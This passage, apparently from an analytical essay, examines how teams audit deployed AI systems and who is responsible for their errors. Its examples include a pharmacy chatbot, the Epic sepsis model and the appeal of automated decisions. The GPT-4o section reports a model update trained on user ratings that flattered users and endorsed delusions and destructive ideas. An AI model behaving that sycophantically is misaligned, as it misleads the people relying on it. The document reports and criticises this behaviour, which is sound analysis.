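7. The pharmacy tells the customers who received wrong answers.

The team then audits each repaired version in the same way. Auditing achieves little if the alert goes to an analyst who needs three managers' approval to switch anything off. Agreeing on the threshold before release also helps, because people explain away a week of bad results once a product is out.

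A rollback, or return to an earlier version, is often the fastest remedy for a faulty update. It works only if the team has kept the old version, and it does not help if the fault was there from the start. A team can also withdraw part of a product. If a pharmacy's chatbot makes errors about drug interactions, the team can send those questions to a pharmacist and let the chatbot continue answering questions about opening hours.

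### Why complaints and ratings are not enough

Users can report only the errors they notice. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 200 are wrong. If customers notice one error in five and report one in ten of those they notice, the pharmacy receives four reports a day. Now suppose an update doubles the number of wrong answers to 400 but makes them more convincing, so that customers notice only one in 20. The pharmacy would receive two reports a day, and a team that watched only complaints would conclude that the update had halved the errors.

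*Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, lists underreporting, missing denominators and delayed warnings among the weaknesses of data gathered from use. A denominator is the number of times people used the device. Without it, a team can't tell whether 50 complaints came from a thousand uses or a million. Complaints can still reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to look for.

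Ratings have a different weakness because they measure whether people liked an answer. In the experiments on personal advice, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher even though those replies made them worse at judging their own conduct. A customer who wants to hear that wine is safe with a new medicine may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that wrongly says so.

### What a random sample can detect

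An audit avoids both problems because it includes answers that nobody complained about and checks whether they are correct. If pharmacists check 500 randomly chosen answers a day and the error rate is 2%, they will find 10 errors on an average day. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3, so counts between 7 and 13 are unremarkable. If the error rate rises to 4%, the expected count rises to 20, more than three standard deviations above the old average.

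The team still has to choose when to act. A low threshold catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

| | Act at 17 errors | Act at 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms while the rate is still 2% | One in about 39 days | One in about 320 days |
| Chance of detecting a rise to 4% on the first day | 78% | 53% |
| Chance of detecting it within three days | 99% | 90% |

The team can tolerate a false alarm every six weeks or so if the alarm only prompts a pharmacist to take a closer look, but it may prefer the higher threshold if the alarm switches the chatbot off for every customer.

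At two minutes per answer, checking 500 answers a day would take almost 17 hours, the work of about two pharmacists. Checking 100 a day would take five days to provide the same evidence, so a smaller audit leaves customers exposed to errors for longer. A team could have another AI system check the answers, but people would first need to measure how many errors that system misses.

An overall error count can also hide a serious fault in a small part of the product. Suppose 2% of questions are in Polish, and a faulty translation raises the error rate for those from 2% to 50%. A daily sample of 500 answers would contain about ten in Polish, five of them wrong, and the expected number of errors in the whole sample would rise only from 10 to about 15. Neither threshold would reliably catch this, but a separate count for each language would. Very rare errors are even harder to detect. A dangerous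 mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in the daily sample about once every 20 days, so pharmacists would need to check many more answers about doses than about opening hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it gave more weight to favourable ratings than to a suspicion, later proved correct, that something was wrong. The company withdrew the update and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

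OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write replies, scoring them with reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

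Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but the checks before release included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the figures against the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

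The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the following two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users had widely reported excessive flattery and even support for delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's fixed instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback, and 500 million people used the product each week.

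User feedback contributed to the fault and helped to reveal it. Ratings in training and in the A/B test recorded whether people liked a reply, but users who complained after release described what was wrong with the replies. The flattery was unusually blatant, and a subtler change might have drawn few complaints and lasted much longer.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination (made-up information), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some versions on volunteers first. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

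OpenAI made these commitments in the days after the event, so they don't show whether it kept them. Its plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of short-term ratings may also repeat the original mistake, because participants in the experiments on personal advice were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. OpenAI told the public what had happened, but it didn't mention in either post contacting people whose doubts or anger the model had encouraged during those days.

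### A sepsis warning system in use

Hospital records often show later whether a prediction was right, so researchers can compare a system's performance in use with its developer's claims. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is hard to recognise early. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from the electronic record, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it to alert their staff. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5.

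*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The area under its ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received timely antibiotics, so it flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have improved.

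Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that the company's own analysis was not wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for finding patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician acted. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in later research, which used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin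 toss.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases. The Michigan study used a different definition of sepsis and a fixed threshold, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns.

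| | Version 1, Michigan study | Version 1, four health systems | Version 2, four health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Score in use | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases detected | 33% | 60% (set) | 60% (set) |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but even at the best one, about three of every four flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases varied from a risk rating of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally. They also suggest suppressing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

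The improvement reached hospitals slowly, and a repair does not help patients at hospitals that still run the old version. In August 2025, by Epic's own count, 95 organisations used version 2, while more than 100 still used the original.

Even version 2's results depend on what counts as an error. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under three established definitions of sepsis, the same predictions scored 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, and the number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that didn't choose a definition before testing could pick the one that made its system look best.

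Dutta and colleagues ran the test silently, storing the predictions without showing them to clinicians. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm, a problem that silent testing avoids. If 20 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents it in ten, the records would show ten correct alerts instead of 20. The model would look less accurate because its alerts had helped prevent sepsis. Wong and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that a wrong alert could look correct. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and researchers identify sepsis partly by these orders. A team that monitors a system in use therefore needs to record what people did after each alert as well as what happened to the patient.

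Hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Such a plan can be short. In an example from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, the hospital reviews the model every quarter and revalidates it if its score falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. Under that rule, Michigan would have had to revalidate its model, which scored 0.63.

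### Correcting decisions about people who never use the system

Banks, welfare offices and landlords use AI systems to make decisions about people who never see the interface. These people have no undo button and often don't know that a system was involved. Researchers call an AI system contestable if it is "open and responsive to human intervention", a definition quoted in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). *Designing for Contestation* (2021) points out that tools for experts to question a system are quite different from an appeal process for the people affected, who may not need to interact with the system at all.

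People can't appeal a decision unless they know about it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. The process that emerged from those responses would notify people of the decision, give them an explanation they could use to find grounds for a challenge, and be accessible to them.

Not every explanation provides such grounds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month, she knows what to aim for next time. But to show that the refusal was wrong, she needs to see which income figure the bank used, because it may be out of date.

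*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a right to test a decision by changing the inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes. An applicant could find out whether a bank's decision depended on her postcode, and the bank wouldn't have to disclose its model. Fraudsters could use these tests to learn how to get past a check, which is a reason to limit them. In high-risk areas, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests.

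Stewart supports the proposal with a review of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 when they had at least some access to evidence about the system and one of 11 when they had none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. It may also reflect how he defined access. He counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about how the system behaved, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage. He also classified every case himself, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved. The figures don't show how many more people would win if they had evidence, though it is hard to see how someone could disprove a score without it.

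People who have obtained evidence can also fail to get a decision corrected. They may have nowhere to appeal, the reviewer may not be bound by any standard, or a successful appeal may change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a prompt and impartial second look that ends in an explanation and a remedy. A reviewer who can only confirm that the software worked as intended can provide neither an explanation nor a remedy. Speed matters because people have to live with the decision in the meantime. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the dispute over Arkansas's system for allocating home care as lasting seven years and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as lasting eight.

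Many people need help with an appeal. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design and evaluate an interface for helping clients contest the decisions of a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors cared most about tools for exploring the system's predictions and information on the procedure. They wanted short explanations in plain language that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. Human intervention remained crucial. The findings are qualitative and concern what counsellors need, so they don't show whether the interface would get more wrong decisions reversed. More broadly, Yurrita Semperena, in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, observes that little is known about whether the elements of contestable AI give people more power over decisions.

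*Contestability on the Margins* suggests that a system could ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, instead of just displaying a phone number. It could also request more information when a case is borderline, which might prevent a wrongful refusal. Both would change the order and content of a form, which is ordinary work for a designer.

Appeals can also improve the system for everyone else. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rules that changed as a result. But like complaints, appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. If a welfare office wrongly refuses 500 people and 100 of them appeal, it may correct 100 decisions and leave 400 people without money. The office needs to audit a random sample of uncontested refusals. When an appeal reveals a faulty data source, it also needs to look for everyone else whose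 case relied on that source.

### Logs and privacy

Audits, appeals and notices to customers all depend on records, but a record of what people ask a pharmacy's chatbot may reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or an HIV infection. Chayn's staff had to read messages from survivors of abuse to discover that users mistook its chatbot for a person, which they could not have learned from star ratings. People who expect somebody to read their questions may also leave out details the chatbot needs to answer correctly.

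A team can audit its system while keeping less data. If pharmacists check 500 of 10,000 answers a day, the pharmacy can soon delete the text of the other 9,500 and remove the names from those it checks. But it may then be unable to tell everyone affected about an error. Suppose the pharmacy deletes records that identify customers after 30 days, then discovers that a leaflet has been wrong for 90. It can contact only those who asked in the last 30 days, and some of the others may still be taking the wrong dose.

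As a compromise, the pharmacy could delete the conversations early but keep a short entry for longer, with a customer number, a date and the version of the leaflet used for the answer. It could then find everyone who had received an answer from the faulty leaflet without keeping their questions. Even this entry would disclose that someone had asked about an HIV medicine, so the pharmacy would have to restrict who could look it up. The pharmacy also couldn't contact people who had used the chatbot without an account, but it could put a correction at the top of the page where they had asked the question, in case they came back.

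## The argument that designers and product teams share responsibility

A product team can audit its system, withdraw a faulty version and contact people who received wrong answers. Whether it owes this work to its users is partly a moral question, so experiments alone can't answer it. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The way a product presents a system's outputs changes how much people rely on them, even when their accuracy stays the same.
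2. People who use an opaque system have few other signs of whether to rely on it.
3. The product team chooses the presentation and can foresee its effects on reliance.
4. Anyone who knowingly invites others to rely on something owes them some care that their reliance is warranted.
5. Therefore the product team shares a forward-looking responsibility for monitoring the system and making its errors correctable.

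A forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure something gets done. The first three premises are empirical, so evidence can support or overturn them. The fourth is moral, so someone could accept the results of every experiment on trust cues and still reject it.

### How far the evidence supports the empirical premises

It is well established that presentation can affect how much people rely on an AI system. In experiments, adding links or explanations changed how readily people accepted the same answers. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a human name, an emoji and a warmer manner made practically no difference to average trust, so a team may have to test which of its choices matter.

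Some users have more ways than others to tell whether an AI system's answer is right. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot has written, and a pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose at once, but a customer reading the same dose at home usually can't. If the argument is sound, the product team owes more care to the customer than to the pharmacist, even when both use the same product.

Foresight is the least secure of the three premises. A team can learn from published research that a fluent explanation makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. But few designers would guess that telling a model to be caring could make it less accurate, and PaperTrail lowered trust in the model without measurably changing reliance. The premise is more defensible if "can foresee" means "could find out with reasonable testing". Teams' control over the presentation also varies by company.

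Even if all four premises are true, they seem to require care only when the team issues the invitation. A team could then test its chatbot thoroughly, release it and move on to another project. The conclusion also depends on the invitation staying open while the system's reliability changes. Leaflets go out of date, and the upstream developer replaces the model. New customers use the pharmacy's chatbot every day, even after the January tests have stopped being a good guide to its answers. The ability to correct the system matters because some errors will get past any test, and monitoring would be of little use to customers if the team couldn't fix the errors it found.

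### Why inviting reliance might create a duty

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting someone means letting them look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it, which leaves one vulnerable to their ill will or indifference.

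Baier's sense of trust is narrower than Lee and See's, which covers machines. A chatbot has neither good will nor ill will, so a customer can rely on it but not trust it in her sense. But the customer can trust the people who run it to care whether the leaflets are current. Most customers have never thought about those people, but they may still trust them in Baier's sense, since she compared trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

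She also proposed a test for whether a relationship of trust is morally sound: it should survive if each side learns what the other is counting on to keep it going. Suppose a team attaches links to every answer because links raise trust, and counts on customers not opening them. Customers who found out would stop taking the links as a good sign, so the relationship fails the test. It would pass if the team attached links only after a pharmacist confirmed that they supported the answer, because customers who learned this would have more reason to trust the answer. The test identifies designs that work only as long as users don't know the reason for them, but it can't be used to decide how many answers to audit.

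T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a person can acquire obligations by raising expectations, even without making a promise. One of his principles requires a person to take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what that person will do, when there is good reason to think that others would lose something significant by relying on those expectations. Another requires anyone who has led someone to form such an expectation, intentionally or negligently, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Including negligence matters here because few product teams set out to mislead anyone. If the pharmacy's chatbot writes "I've checked this for you", customers may reasonably expect that the pharmacy has arranged some kind of check. The pharmacy can arrange one, change the wording or warn customers before they rely on the message.

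Scanlon wrote about expectations of what a person will do, not of how a machine will perform. His principles therefore fit the expectation that a pharmacy keeps its leaflets current better than the expectation that a particular answer is right. Under his principles, a warning is sometimes enough. But a step is hardly reasonable if it has little prospect of preventing the loss, so a team could hardly claim that a fixed "AI can make mistakes" notice fulfills its duty, since the notice doesn't help customers find the wrong answers.

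Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone answerable for harm caused by software: the number of people involved, the acceptance of bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. The acceptance of bugs is especially relevant to AI. If everyone agrees that software always contains errors, a harmful error can start to seem like nobody's fault, and a notice that AI makes mistakes can encourage the same attitude. Nissenbaum accepted that some bugs are unavoidable, but she wanted a clear standard of care so that people could judge whether the makers had done what anyone could fairly expect of them.

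None of this proves the moral premise. Someone who believes that people owe one another only what they have agreed to will say that the terms of service determine what a team owes its users. But on that view, a host who tells guests that the ice on the lake is safe, without having looked at it, would owe nothing to a guest who falls through. Most people would say that the host should have checked, and that how thoroughly depends on the danger. The premise likewise requires only "some care", which means much less for a team whose product recommends films than for one whose product answers questions about insulin.

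### Duty and blame

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of his ship. The first responsibility is a duty that he has from the moment he takes command, even if the voyage goes perfectly. The second concerns whether he must answer for something that has already happened.

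The argument concludes only that teams are responsible in the first sense, that of having a duty. A team can do its duty and someone may still get hurt, because even a daily audit will probably miss a rare but dangerous mistake for a while. The team may not be to blame for the harm, but it still has to repair the fault and tell the people affected. A team that audits nothing neglects its duty even if, by luck, no customer is harmed that year.

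Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what they were free to do. This can be hard to judge. For example, OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite a known risk of sycophancy and some testers' misgivings, but most of the other evidence looked good. OpenAI had a duty to test later models for sycophancy, however much blame it deserved for that release.

### The problem of many hands

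The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter, or on the organisation as a whole, which would mean no individual has to answer for anything.

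AI products involve at least as many people. Suppose an out-of-date leaflet leads the pharmacy's chatbot to give 100 wrong answers in a month. Customers have to click to see the leaflet's date because of the designer's choice, so only 10 notice the problem and 90 rely on the answer. If the designer had put the date beside the answer, 40 would have noticed. An audit would have found the problem halfway through the month, and the pharmacist in charge of the leaflets could have prevented it altogether. The table shows what would have happened if one of these people had acted differently.

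| What one person could have done | People relying on a wrong answer | People spared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 90 | – |
| Designer displays the date | 60 | 30 |
| Manager arranges an audit | 45 | 45 |
| Pharmacist updates the leaflet | 0 | 90 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 165, although only 90 people relied on a wrong answer. One person's responsibility in this sense doesn't shrink because another's is larger. The pharmacist could have spared everyone, but the designer could still have spared 30. Each of the three can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented at least as much harm as they could, or that the harm would have been smaller if a colleague had done more, but neither statement excuses them.

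### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

The public may blame one person for an accident that many people helped cause. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the nearest human operator of an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

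Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers had planned. A relief valve also opened as planned, but it jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this.

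The operators had no direct reading of how much cooling water there was. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Amid confusing alarms, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission called for more attention to how people and computers interact, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made matters worse, but she objects that "human error" generally refers to the operator. The phrase leaves out the people who designed a control room without the necessary readings, and the managers who had known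 about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press reported a computer error. Elish suggests that the technician wasn't blamed because he or she could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and because investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the public heard of the accidents. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is sudden and widely reported, and when the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

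Approval prompts put users of software agents in a position like that of the operators in the accidents Elish describes. If an agent deletes a folder, the log will record that the user clicked "approve", but it may not record how little information the prompt contained. A few famous accidents can't establish how often this kind of blame occurs, and Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. But the accidents do show why an investigation that ends with the user's last click can miss the decisions that made the click likely.

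### An experiment on who loses trust

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge a human expert who works with an AI assistant. The 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In half of the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or was alerted automatically by an AI assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

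People trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same adviser again. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. Neither the presence of an AI assistant nor whether it stepped in by itself significantly changed how much trust people lost in the adviser. The average loss was generally smallest with automatic monitoring, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

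This is weaker support for the moral crumple zone than it may seem. The adviser had made the mistake and the AI assistant was always right, so participants had good reason to trust the adviser less. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues suggest that people hold the human expert responsible, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from trust ratings and never asked about responsibility. To test Elish's idea, researchers would have to let the AI assistant make the mistake and the adviser pass it on.

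The result is still relevant to a company that puts a human face on an AI product. If the pharmacy places a named pharmacist's photograph beside the chatbot's answers, customers who discover an error may well trust that pharmacist less. The people who chose the model, the leaflets and the audit schedule don't appear on the screen, so customers can't direct their distrust at them.

### What 272 experts said about responsibility for overreliance

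*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, including "overreliance and unsafe use". The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then change their own. Participants rated responsibility only for risks they knew about, and 111 of them reported expertise in overreliance.

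They chose among seven kinds of actor, which did not include designers or product teams. The closest, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the "AI deployer", an organisation that builds an AI system into its own operations or a product or service. The pharmacy would be a deployer, while the company that trained its model would be a developer of general-purpose AI.

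For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. Both had median ratings of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. People affected by AI systems mostly had ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the systems' users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues also report that deployers had moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

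One participant's comment on overreliance comes close to the argument about product teams. The participant granted that developers have primary responsibility "in some sense", but pointed out that the companies that buy or license their models can ignore even effective safeguards. If deployers don't use the available methods for reducing overreliance, the participant wrote, "it will be their responsibility". Another participant observed that generative AI is right so often that people stop being suspicious and miss its large errors. A third expected most harm to come from people who use the systems unsafely because they don't understand the systems' limitations.

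These comments are useful as arguments, but they don't show what most experts thought about overreliance. Saeri and colleagues selected them partly because each offered different reasoning. The ratings have a more basic limitation because each combines whether an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. A company could therefore get a high rating mainly because it is able to act, but the argument's conclusion is about what a team ought to do.

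Participants also differed in how they understood the question. One, writing about fraud, rejected the high ratings for governance bodies, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they punish. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that further data won't resolve it. Specialists in AI risk know more than most people about what developers and deployers can do, but they have no special authority on what anyone owes to users.

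### Adults answer for their own choices

One objection is that adults are responsible for what they choose to believe and do. A participant in the Delphi study, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife. The participant argued that if society held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would eventually sell only blunt knives. This worry is reasonable because a team that fears every misuse may add so many warnings and delays that careful users get a worse product. People also pass up chances to check, as most participants did in the experiments with links.

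The best reply is that people are responsible for a choice only to the extent that they could understand it. A pharmacy customer can't see that an answer is wrong the way anyone can see that a knife is sharp. In 2015, according to Elish, Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. A driver who does so can at least look into the next lane first. A user who approves a command such as "python3 setup.py" often has no comparable way to check what it will do. If the approval prompt left out the information the user needed, the team that wrote it can't treat the user's click as informed consent.

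Leaving all the checking to users is also inefficient. If customers spent two minutes checking each of the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers, they would need about 333 hours in total, compared with about 17 for the pharmacists' random sample. The sample won't catch every wrong answer. But if it reveals an out-of-date leaflet, correcting the leaflet improves all later answers that use it, whereas customers who check their own answers usually can't correct anyone else's.

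This reply still leaves users with some responsibility. Someone who reads "This leaflet is from 2019; ask the pharmacist before combining these medicines" and combines them anyway has made an informed choice. The more clearly a product shows its weak points and the easier it makes checking, the more responsibility passes to the user. A team that wants to rely on its users' judgment therefore has a reason to improve the interface.

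### The upstream developer made the errors

A product team that rents a model didn't train it and can't inspect or repair it. One Delphi participant, writing about misinformation, could not "overstate how much more responsible" the companies upstream are, and saw them as the best point of intervention. The ratings for general-purpose developers suggest that many other participants agreed. On this view, the pharmacy's designers are no more responsible for a model's false statements than a bookseller is for a misprint.

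The argument depends on who invited people to rely on the output, not on who made the error. The pharmacy invited that reliance when it offered the chatbot for questions about medicines. Similarly, a bookseller who recommends a book as a guide to safe doses has done more than sell it. Some errors also come from outside the model, as with the outdated leaflet. And the pharmacy sees what its customers ask, which the upstream developer may not.

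Another participant similarly argued that deployers should be held primarily responsible for the spread of unreliable information, because they choose the defaults and safeguards, run the monitoring and profit when people use the product more. This argument could also apply to overreliance, though the comment was about a different risk.

The objection does limit what the duty can require. The pharmacy's team can't retrain the model, so its duty is to find errors, report them to the developer, restrict the chatbot to questions it answers well and, if necessary, switch it off. The developer has duties too, because the moral premise also applies to it. One participant described companies that switch on a platform's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work as advertised. These companies are relying on a system they can't inspect, at the seller's invitation, so the seller owes them care for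 the same reason they owe care to their customers.

The objection hardly applies to the best-known chatbots, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop the models and release products that use them. The people who design the interface may work in a different department from those who train the model, but their employer can't pass the responsibility to a supplier.

### Employees carry out company decisions

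Designers don't own the product. A manager may tell them to make a warning smaller, and if they refuse, a colleague can quickly do it instead. It may seem unfair to hold designers morally responsible for the company's decisions, particularly when the company keeps the profits.

Thompson considered excuses like these from public officials. He accepted that pressure from above can reduce a person's blame, but not that a subordinate position removes responsibility. A designer who drew a misleading screen still bears some responsibility for it, even if someone else would have drawn it otherwise. However, his reply applies only to what designers contribute. It doesn't show that they have a duty to monitor the system if they can't see the logs or stop a release, because nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do.

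The reply therefore requires a distinction between the team's duty and the individual designer's. The team, acting for the company, is responsible for monitoring and correction because this work requires pharmacists to judge answers, engineers to restore an earlier version and a manager to pay for both. If the company withholds the people or the authority, whoever made that decision is mainly responsible for the failure.

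An individual designer's duty is smaller and covers the parts of the job the designer controls, such as wording a button honestly and testing whether people notice errors as well as whether they like the product. It also includes telling someone with authority about a known problem. A designer who reported that customers were missing the leaflet's date, and whose manager refused to move it, has done most of what anyone could ask, even though the team has failed its customers. If people could die because information is hidden, the designer may also have to refuse to do the work.

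Without this distinction, the argument could lead to the injustice that Elish describes. A company might call its designers the conscience or the stewards of an AI system, give them no power to delay a release, and blame them when something goes wrong, which would make them a moral crumple zone. Anyone who asks designers to accept responsibility for oversight should therefore also establish what the designers will be able to stop.

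### Responsibility shared by all is borne by none

One objection is that if the user, the designer, the manager, the upstream developer and the regulator are all responsible, each may wait for the others to act. Saeri and colleagues call this an accountability sink. They also describe the opposite, defence in depth, in which each party adds a safeguard and one catches what another missed. Sharing responsibility can lead to either outcome, so the objection identifies a real danger.

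A team can reduce the danger by assigning each part of the shared duty, such as reviewing the sample or responding to an alert, to a named person, with a deputy to cover holidays. If a task has no owner, everyone who knows this has a duty to get it assigned, which may only require raising it at a meeting. The pharmacy example with three people also shows why sharing a duty needn't dilute it, since the designer could have spared 30 customers, however much responsibility the pharmacist bore.

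This works less well between companies, because the pharmacy and its upstream developer have no common manager to assign the tasks. If the developer changes the model without notice, each company may assume that the other has tested it with questions about medicines. Saeri and colleagues conclude that primary responsibility should remain with general-purpose developers and governance bodies, and that other parties should add protections without replacing theirs. The argument about product teams is consistent with this, because giving the pharmacy a duty doesn't relieve the developer of its own. Their contract could require the developer to announce each change a month ahead and the pharmacy to repeat its audit before customers use the new version.

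## The limits of what designers and product teams can control

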